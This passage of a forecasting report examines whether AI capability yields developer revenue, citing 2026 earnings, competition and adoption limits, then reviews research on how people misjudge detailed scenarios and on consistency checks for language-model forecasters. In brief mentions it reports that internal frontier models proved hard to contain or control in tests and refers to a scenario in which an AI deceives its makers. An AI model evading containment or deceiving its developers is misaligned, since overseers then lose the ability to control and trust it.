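The time horizon is more useful for forecasting because METR has measured it for many models since 2019, though even that trend may not hold for messier work. Researchers could build a similar record for coordination by giving successive models the same tasks, number of agents and opportunities to communicate, then counting how often the agents cooperated against instructions. They could measure autonomy in use by recording how often people keep approval steps for the same job as agents become more reliable. With results from several generations of models, a forecaster could estimate whether coordination and autonomy rise with capability instead of assuming they do.

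## Whether greater capability brings commercial benefit

Companies report commercial benefit in dollars, which makes it the easiest of the five features to measure. It is also one of the easiest to assume. In *AI 2027*, as in many scenarios, a company builds a better system, earns more money and spends it on the next system. But a capability becomes profit only if four things happen. It has to exist, its developer has to deploy it, customers have to pay for it, and the developer has to have money left after covering its costs. By the chain rule:

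P(profit) = P(exists) × P(deployed | exists) × P(paid for | deployed) × P(money left | paid for)

If the capability certainly exists and the other three links have illustrative probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the developer profits with probability 0.43.

A forecast of profit needs all four terms, but a forecast of whether the developer can afford its next model does not. Investors have covered AI companies' losses for years, so a developer can keep growing without profit and sometimes with very little revenue. Treating all four terms as necessary for further progress would be an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

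### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from invention to effect into three stages. *Capability existence* comes when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows include that ability. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Expert surveys show a similar gap. Their median date for the full automation of labour is decades later than their median date for machines that could do the work.

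None of these stages is about money. A developer could earn billions from businesses whose productivity hasn't yet risen.

Electricity is the usual precedent for a long delay. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. The economic historian Paul David, who made the comparison famous, traced the delay to factory design. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work.

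Because that delay came after deployment, it is a weaker precedent for developers' revenue than for effects on the economy. A power company could bill a factory as soon as it supplied electricity, long before the factory became more productive. But a business that sees no gain from AI can cancel its subscription far more easily than a factory could go back to steam.

Sarma and colleagues also explain why AI may spread faster than electricity did. Developers can distribute software almost instantly through cloud services, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself. Faster distribution and sign-ups shorten the path to deployment, but the slow part of electrification came afterwards. To shorten that part, AI would have to help organisations change how they work.

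### Capabilities that developers don't sell

Governments can prevent a company from deploying a capability it has developed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The two models were unavailable for 19 days of Anthropic's second quarter. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the withdrawal and adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 144% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It might have grown faster without the order, but the short interruption didn't stop its growth. A ban that lasted several months or also covered older models could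 have a larger effect.

Developers may also hold models back themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer think the strongest models can be safely released, and some staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow or hold back releases, but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

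If the companies keep their best models to themselves, as happens with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, those models will earn nothing directly. They could still increase revenue indirectly, by speeding up research or helping to train smaller models that the company can sell. But revenue would then be a poor guide to what the company's best system can do.

This matters because some forecasters use revenue as evidence of capability. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue to their methods for predicting when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They prefer to measure how much AI speeds up the engineers' work. Revenue has the advantage of being visible to outsiders, but the predicted date would be too late if developers were keeping their best models private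 or cutting prices, and too early if the money came from advertising.

### What the two leading developers earn and spend

Rapid revenue growth is the best evidence that greater capability brings commercial benefit. Nolan reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled over the same period, to $10 billion. Few products have found paying customers so quickly, and the growth came as models became much more capable.

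| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | About 47% | Almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | About 12 times | Almost 3 times |
| Adjusted operating result as a share of revenue | 15% profit | 109% loss |

The two revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Part of Anthropic's lead may therefore come from this difference in accounting.

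OpenAI is still far from profitable. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, and it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter. The loss still grew, because costs rose by $4.1 billion between the two quarters while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion.

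Whether Anthropic made a profit in the third quarter depends on the measure. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company attributes the loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The loss also includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made a profit, although its margin fell from 19% to 15%. Share-based pay is a real cost to the company's owners, so the adjusted figure somewhat overstates its profitability.

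Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue, according to CNBC, as quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Most of this was an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders can convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The $104 billion is therefore poor evidence that AI is unprofitable, because the loss grew largely as a result of investors expecting AI to make money.

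Investors have invested heavily in the expectation that more capable AI will be profitable. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). These figures show what investors believe about future profit, but they don't prove that the profit will come.

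Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion for computing power to the end of the decade, according to a Korean summary of Wall Street Journal reporting (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). Spread evenly over the four years to 2030, that would be nearly $190 billion a year. Current revenue shows that customers will pay for capable AI, but not that they will pay as much as the developers' plans require.

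### Rivals, open weights and falling prices

Customers' spending can stall, as it did at OpenAI in the autumn. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and around 20% below its internal target. Annualised revenue is the revenue from a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a year. If it stayed at $50 billion, the fourth quarter would still bring in $12.5 billion, more than the third, so OpenAI's quarterly revenue could keep growing for a while after its monthly revenue had stopped.

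The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed the flat revenue on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the larger version of that model second in the world. One early user disliked the model and recommended one from Anthropic for coding. A model can therefore be among the most capable ever sold and still disappoint commercially if customers can buy one they like better. But GPT-6.2's reception can't explain the whole plateau, because OpenAI released the model only in mid-November, about six weeks into the two months of flat revenue.

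The episode suggests that revenue depends on a developer's lead over its rivals as well as on its models' capability. Scenarios that follow one company tend to hide the difference between these two factors, because they grow together. If all developers improve at the same speed, capability can rise greatly without giving any of them more power to charge high prices.

Suppose an accounting firm uses AI for work that would otherwise cost $100,000 in wages, and running the model costs the developer $2,000. A developer without rivals might charge $60,000. If a second developer offers an equally good model, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price approaches $2,000, and the firm saves almost $98,000. The model's capability and the value of its work are the same in both cases, but competition moves nearly all of the developer's profit to the firm.

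Open-weight models make this more likely. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, so their developers can't control the price. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about six months behind. A closed model that cost $3 billion to train and earned $500 million a month above its running costs would need six months to repay its training. With a three-month lead, it would earn back only half before customers could get an equally good model for little more than the cost of running it.

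That example assumes that customers switch at once, and most don't. To switch, businesses have to retrain staff, adapt their software and repeat security reviews, and a benchmark score may miss qualities that matter in their work. Anthropic's adjusted profit of 15%, with an open model only three months behind, is evidence that a short lead can still have commercial value.

Cheaper models also compete by being good enough for a customer's task. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) compared two Meta models on Artificial Analysis's general index. Muse Ember scored 36 and Muse Wonder 44, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, scored 65. A business that sorts invoices may need nothing better than Ember, so more capable models wouldn't make it spend more, while a business trying to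 design a drug might pay a great deal for a model that scores 65 rather than 44.

Price competition already affects developers' reported revenue. Anthropic says that contractual discounts and lower prices for new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by about $5.4 billion in that period, so the reductions cut its growth by roughly a tenth. OpenAI's price cuts, by contrast, seem to have helped it, since Dina lists them among the reasons for its strong third quarter. Lower prices can raise a developer's revenue if they attract enough new use, but they leave less profit on each sale.

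*The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026), an essay on the side effects of AI, quotes an ambition from OpenAI's leadership to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". A company can't charge much per unit for something that cheap. The essay borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea that an abundance of one thing makes another scarce. Applied to profit, this suggests that money will go to whoever controls what stays scarce. At present that includes chips and datacentres, and Anthropic passes some of its customers' money to suppliers when it buys expensive short-term computing. A developer could also earn from other products, such as advertising. ChatGPT's advertising business has reached an annualised $3 billion, but advertisers pay for users' attention and may not care whether the model can prove theorems.

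### Whether institutions will set the pace

Even a developer with no rivals needs customers who can use its product. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. The essay announces a new research organisation and its outlook, so it presents a position to test, with few measurements.

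Kapoor and colleagues disagree with two camps. The first, which they say includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome any obstacle. These critics concentrate on slowing capabilities because they think little else will matter. The second camp treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this camp identifies obstacles well but often does no more than that.

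Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and risks to patients. If developing a drug takes ten years, and six of them are spent giving it to patients and waiting for results, then by Amdahl's law, making everything else instantaneous would make the whole process only about 1.7 times faster. Kapoor and colleagues treat this limit as a starting point and ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. Their position therefore doesn't imply a fixed delay, and a society that reformed its institutions quickly would see effects sooner.

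Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had earlier taken a similar view of adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word wasn't meant to play down AI.

Their opponents can reply, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, that capable AI could speed up its own adoption. Much of what slows an organisation down is the work of connecting a new system to old databases, rewriting procedures, training staff and preparing documents for a regulator. An AI that can do a skilled person's job can do a good part of this, whereas the electric motors in the factories David describes couldn't help redesign the buildings. New companies built around AI could also take customers from slow ones, so that an industry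 changes even if its existing firms don't.

This reply is persuasive where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour. It is much weaker where people must wait for results, as in a trial that measures survival after five years, or where the law requires a licensed person to decide. Competition from new companies also works less well in medicine or banking, because a new hospital or bank needs permission to open. Adoption will therefore probably be very uneven, fast in software and slow in fields with strict rules. Researchers could learn which side is closer to the truth by recording how long hospitals, courts and banks take to adopt each generation of models after it can do a given job. If the delay shrinks with each generation, AI is probably helping with its own adoption.

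Slow adoption by institutions would hurt developers' revenue more later than at first. Anthropic's strongest markets have been coding and office productivity, where a customer can start using a new model within a day. To earn several times as much, developers will probably need customers in fields that change slowly.

Slow adoption elsewhere might do little to delay AI research itself. A company that builds a better coding model can give it to its own engineers immediately, without approval from a hospital board or licensing body. Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that research will be automated quickly, which is that AI performs better on tasks with checkable results than on open-ended ones. A reader can accept their view of institutions and reject their view of research, or the reverse, though people often debate the two as one question.

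### How much a shortage of money would delay later capability

If greater capability does not bring profit, further advances can take longer, because revenue helps pay for computing power. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) gives slower growth in AI developers' revenue as one reason, alongside tighter financing and delays to American datacentres.

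To turn lower spending into later dates, a forecaster needs a model of how capability depends on computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide one for METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power too. Slower growth in computing power therefore does damage twice, by holding back the size of training runs and the quality of algorithms. Since the horizon and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple relationship:

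growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

The constant c comes from OpenAI's past record. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

They then use OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend had continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period. If the horizon doubles every year before 2028 and every two years afterwards, a milestone two doublings beyond 2028 arrives two years late, and one four doublings beyond arrives four years late.

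Whitfill and colleagues checked one consequence of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with different amounts of computing power but the same methods. The horizon rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

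The model starts from spending, so it doesn't estimate how much spending falls when revenue is lower than expected. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, covers more of the cycle: investment buys computing power, which automates tasks, and automation leads to more economic output and further investment. But its results describe the economy as a whole, so a forecaster would still have to decide how much of the gain reaches the developers who buy the chips.

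Spending may also take time to fall after a company loses revenue. Forlini reports that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. At that rate, its reserves would last almost three years. But investors can react sooner. OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wants to raise.

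Progress since 2025 has already overtaken the model's dates. Whitfill and colleagues started from a horizon that doubled every seven months, and METR now estimates 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, so a working month of about 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, or between nine and ten months at the current pace. If computing power grew half as fast and the proportional rule still held, those doublings would take about 19 months. Because the milestone is already close, a shortage of money would delay it by less than a year instead of four years.

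The rule may no longer hold. It leaves out research labour, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and sketch a version with labour in an appendix. In that version, slower growth in computing power matters less if the supply of researchers keeps growing. AI may already be adding to that supply, judging by the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated. A developer short of money would still be limited to some extent, since AI researchers also run on chips.

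Other forecasters who allow for AI's help with research get shorter delays:

| Estimate | Change assumed | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in computing power slows from about 2028 | One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The same | One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Slower growth in training computing power and research staff | Jump from automated coding to superintelligence | About 6 to 12 months |
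| Larsen and Dean | Limit on research to improve capabilities from January 2027 | "Intelligence explosion", driven by AI automating AI research | 1 year |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal to slow AI. It would have companies disclose how they use their computing power and move much of it away from research that makes models more capable, with a 15% cap. In its example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on such research and 19% on serving customers. After the change, research gets 19% and serving customers gets 51%.

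Under this plan, a developer could earn more while its capabilities improved more slowly. The same could happen without any agreement. A company under pressure from shareholders might use its chips to serve paying customers, while a rival with patient investors and hardly any revenue might put nearly all of its chips into research. Commercial success lets a developer buy more computing power, but it also gives the developer a reason to use less of it to build the next model.

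## Experiments on how people judge detailed scenarios

A forecaster who knew all the evidence about agents, coordination and revenue would still have to turn it into probabilities. Psychologists have studied this step since the 1970s, often by asking people how likely a short story is. They found that people often judge a story with added detail to be more likely than the same story without it, and tend to give an event a higher probability once someone lists the ways it could happen. Separating a scenario into its parts can reduce the first error but make the second worse.

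### Why a story can seem likelier than its ending

The best-known experiment concerns a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students to rank eight statements about her by probability. One was that Linda is a bank teller. Another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one. Yet 89% of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked the longer statement higher, as did 85% of 32 doctoral students with several advanced courses in statistics and decision theory. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

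The students seem to have judged probability by resemblance. Linda sounds much more like a feminist than a bank teller, so adding feminism to the statement makes it fit her better. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

Making the comparison more obvious helped less than one might expect. Of 142 undergraduates who saw only the two statements being compared, 85% chose the longer one as more probable. When another group was offered an imaginary $10 bet on one of the two, 56% still picked the longer statement. Training in statistics made a clear difference only when the comparison was this obvious. In that kind of test, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses judged the longer statement more probable.

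AI scenarios usually persuade by describing causes, and Tversky and Kahneman found the same error when events seemed causally linked. They told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29%, although each event was just as likely as before. The apparent causal link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error.

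Professional forecasters were also susceptible. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate, from 0.14% to 0.47%. These averages are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

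Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely both are together. A diplomatic break is easy to imagine if the Soviet Union invades Poland, and that higher conditional probability raises the estimate for the whole story. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake by judging how likely Agent-4 is to deceive its makers once research is automated, then treating the answer as the probability that both happen.

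No individual forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The comparison proves that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which was wrong. The mention of Poland may have made an unlikely story too vivid, or it may have reminded people of a real route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. Readers can learn from a detailed AI scenario in the same way. Someone who learns of a new way to lose control of an AI may be right to raise their estimate of losing control, but must still give the detailed story a lower probability than loss of control by any route.

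The effect is probably strongest for explanations that readers wouldn't have thought of themselves. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several accusations by likelihood. Half saw the accusation that he had killed an employee, and the other half saw that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% of the group given the motive. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely on its own and is not obvious. For most readers, a technical account of how training made a model deceptive would meet all three conditions.

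### What "and" and "probable" mean

Critics object that participants may have understood the questions differently from the experimenters, in which case the experiment tests how people interpret words rather than whether they can reason. In ordinary conversation, "bank teller" might seem to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist when the alternative is "feminist bank teller". The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer also stress that "probable" has everyday meanings, such as plausible or believable, that don't follow the laws of probability. A student who thinks the question is about which description of Linda is more believable can sensibly choose the longer one.

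Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated much of this. They asked 119 students to rate how likely each statement about Linda was on a nine-point scale. Rating the statements separately gave the students no reason to read "bank teller" as "not a feminist", but 82% still rated the longer statement higher. In a test that used neither "and" nor "probable", 260 students chose a sequence of colours to bet on before someone rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green to the start of that sequence, which made it less likely to appear but closer to the die's mix of colours. Of the 125 students who played for a real prize of $25, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

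These replies are convincing for some of the experiments but leave some doubt about the Linda problem. The Istanbul results are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The forecasters gave percentages, so they had little reason to read "probability" as "believability", and those who saw only the diplomatic break had no second statement to contrast it with.

The critics' best evidence is that the error shrinks when people think about numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman found this themselves in further versions of the health survey, which asked students how many men had suffered a heart attack and how many were both over 55 and had suffered one.

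| Form of the question | Students who gave the combination the higher figure |
|---|---|
| Percentage of men | 65% of 147 |
| Percentage, after also estimating the share over 55 | 31% of 159 |
| Number out of 100 men | 25% of 117 |
| Number out of 100, after also estimating the number over 55 | 11% of 360 |

Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation is that asking "how many" makes the question's mathematical meaning clear, while Tversky and Kahneman's is that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another. The first row of the table favours Tversky and Kahneman, because even the percentage question asked about a share of the men surveyed and never used the word "probable".

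In the table, estimating the second feature before the combination roughly halved the errors, which is direct evidence that unbundling helps. Counting cases is harder to apply to AI because there is only one future. A forecaster can imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many have AI that is both agentic and unitary, but this may help less than thinking about a group of real men.

### How listing possibilities raises an estimate

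The conjunction fallacy concerns a single story. A forecaster who unbundles a scenario usually considers many, and this creates a different problem. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. With s for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

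P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A general description of an event usually brings to mind only some of the ways it could happen. In the unpacking effect, people judge the same event more probable when more of those ways are spelled out, because this adds support for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster estimates the chance that somebody will steal an AI company's best model next year. "Theft" has a support of 20 and "no theft" a support of 80, so the forecaster answers 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%. A colleague then splits "theft" into theft by a foreign government, by criminals, by an employee acting alone, and by anyone else. These have supports of 12, 8, 7 and 3, which add up to 30. The answer rises to 30 / (30 + 80), or 27%, although the four cases include nothing that "theft" didn't already cover.

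Asking about each type of theft separately can inflate the total further. If the forecaster judges each type against a vague alternative with a support of 80, the four answers are 13%, 9%, 8% and 4%, which add up to 34%, compared with 20% for theft as a whole.

The same effect can lower an estimate if the forecaster unpacks the alternative. Thieves might not try, might fail to get in, or might be caught while copying the files. If listing these possibilities raises the support for "no theft" from 80 to 120, the probability of theft falls from 20% to 14%. A report that describes six ways for AI to go wrong and covers all other outcomes with "otherwise, things go well" will therefore tend to raise its readers' estimate of the danger. Describing six safety measures and one vague danger will tend to lower it.

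The judged probabilities of a set of possibilities don't always add up to too much. Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, they add up to exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below what the laws of probability allow. A forecaster therefore can't correct for unpacking by subtracting a fixed amount. *Support Theory* also reports that the parts' total exceeds the whole by less when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, which agrees with the health survey.

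### Tetlock's exercises with political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what happens when experts work through scenarios on their own subject. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is best known for finding that "foxes", open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, predict better than "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big theory. The scenario exercises in its seventh chapter produced an exception to this finding. Consultants had long sold scenario planning as a cure for overconfidence, and Tetlock tested it by asking his experts to imagine, in increasing detail, various ways Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop, and to estimate the probabilities.

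Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to Econlib's (2006) discussion of the chapter. A story in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States seemed plausible, and so did the alternatives. The experts raised the probability of each without lowering the others enough to keep the total at 100%.

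The foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for experts than for people with only a general knowledge of the subject. It was also larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. Perhaps specialists know more and so can fill in a story with more convincing detail.

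Hedgehogs resisted because they dismissed most of the alternatives. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found the same tendency in judgments about the past. Experts who were strongly committed to a theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. Dismissing alternatives kept the hedgehogs' totals closer to 100% in the exercises, but it made them worse forecasters in general.

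The evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they inflated the totals. A total of 158% is wrong whatever happened to Canada, but the experts' accuracy depends on the outcome. Econlib reports that participants raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, whereas LeCompte describes the evidence of lower accuracy as limited. Canada didn't break up, so anyone who raised the probability of a breakup looks less accurate in hindsight. But Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and a slightly different vote could have made the same experts look more accurate.

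Scenario exercises can also partly correct people's tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. When Tetlock's experts thought about how things might have gone otherwise, their recollections moved closer to what they had actually predicted. However, their probabilities for alternative histories again added up to well over 100%.

### Why making the total 100% is not enough

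One remedy is to adjust people's estimates until they satisfy the laws of probability. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) describes statistical methods for doing this after the estimates have been given, and notes that the adjustment can improve accuracy. For mutually exclusive outcomes, the simplest method divides each probability by the total.

Dividing the probabilities by their sum makes them add up to 100%, but it can leave much of the distortion in place. Suppose an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After a scenario exercise, the expert gives 15% to each of four ways of breaking up and still gives 80% to staying together, for a total of 140%. Dividing by 1.4 leaves a 57% chance of staying together and a 43% chance of breaking up. The probability of a breakup has more than doubled, perhaps only because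 the exercise described four ways of breaking up and one of staying together.

When Tetlock confronted his experts with their inconsistent totals, foxes tended to keep the relative weights from the exercise, much as this calculation does, while hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates. Returning to them removes the inflation but also discards anything the experts learned from the exercise. A forecaster can do better by recording an estimate beforehand, describing the continuation of the status quo in as much detail as the changes, and then revising the estimate only if a new fact justifies it, not merely because the possibilities have been listed.

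This complicates the advice to unbundle, because the effect on the estimate depends on how the outcome is split. A forecaster can split a catastrophe into everything it requires (capable AI, goals that conflict with people's and a failure of control) or into the routes that lead to it, such as a single rogue system, a group of agents or a government that misuses AI. Tversky and Kahneman review research which found that people generally give a combination of events a higher probability than they would get by multiplying their own estimates for its parts. Splitting an outcome into requirements therefore tends to lower the estimate, while splitting it into routes tends to raise it.

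An analyst could push the estimate up or down just by choosing how to divide the question, so it is useful to divide it both ways. The requirements and the routes describe the same catastrophe, so multiplying the probabilities of the requirements should give the same result as adding the probabilities of the routes. If the first calculation gives 2% and the second gives 25%, the estimates are inconsistent, but the analyst doesn't yet know which one to change.

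### Consistency checks on language models

Language models now make forecasts too, and researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are consistent before the outcomes are known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that generates logically related questions, asks a model each one separately and compares the answers. This resembles the Istanbul study, except that one forecaster answers every version. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 70% and B a probability of 60%. Its probability for "A and B" must then be between 30% and 60% to pass the check.

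Paleka and colleagues use ten such rules. Four of them correspond closely to errors that people make with scenarios:

| Rule | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| "A and B" is no more likely than A or B alone | The conjunction fallacy |
| "A or B" is as likely as A plus "B without A" | The unpacking effect |
| "A and B" equals A times "B given A" | Mistaking a conditional probability for a joint one |
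| B equals its average probability with and without A, weighted by how likely A is | Taking a bundled assumption for granted |

The forecaster in the invented example at the start of the report broke the last rule by assuming the whole bundle was true and answering 20%, when the weighted average was only 11.4%.

Paleka and colleagues measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is by treating the probabilities as prices and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01 on their scale, which they set as the threshold for failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by ten points, but their formula gives a profit of about 0.06. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits forecasts of catastrophe, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

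The researchers tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their consistency with their accuracy on questions whose answers were known by September 2024. More consistent forecasters were more accurate. For some consistency rules, including those about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but consistency with other rules gave little indication of accuracy. A more capable model may do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that consistency causes accuracy.

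A further experiment suggests that making a model's forecasts more consistent often doesn't make them more accurate. The researchers built a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the contradictions. Consistency improved on the rules the program targeted, but not on other rules, and the forecasts became no more accurate. This contrasts with the finding that such adjustments can help people. Perhaps people's errors partly cancel out when they reconcile their answers, while a model's related answers share the same mistake. The experiment used models from 2024, so it is only weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

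A perfectly consistent model can still accept a bundled assumption. If it assigns a 99% probability to any capable AI being a single agent, it can answer every question accordingly and pass all ten checks. The checks would reveal a forecaster that ignores alternatives it considers likely, but not one that wrongly considers them unlikely. Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will let researchers compare consistency with accuracy over a longer period.

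### From the laboratory to AI forecasts

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and warn that the results don't show how common such errors are in general. People who write AI forecasts also have advantages over students ranking statements about Linda. Forecasters know the rules of probability, can spend weeks on a question and often compare the parts with the whole. *AI 2027*, for example, gives median dates for a superhuman coder that are later than the date in its story.

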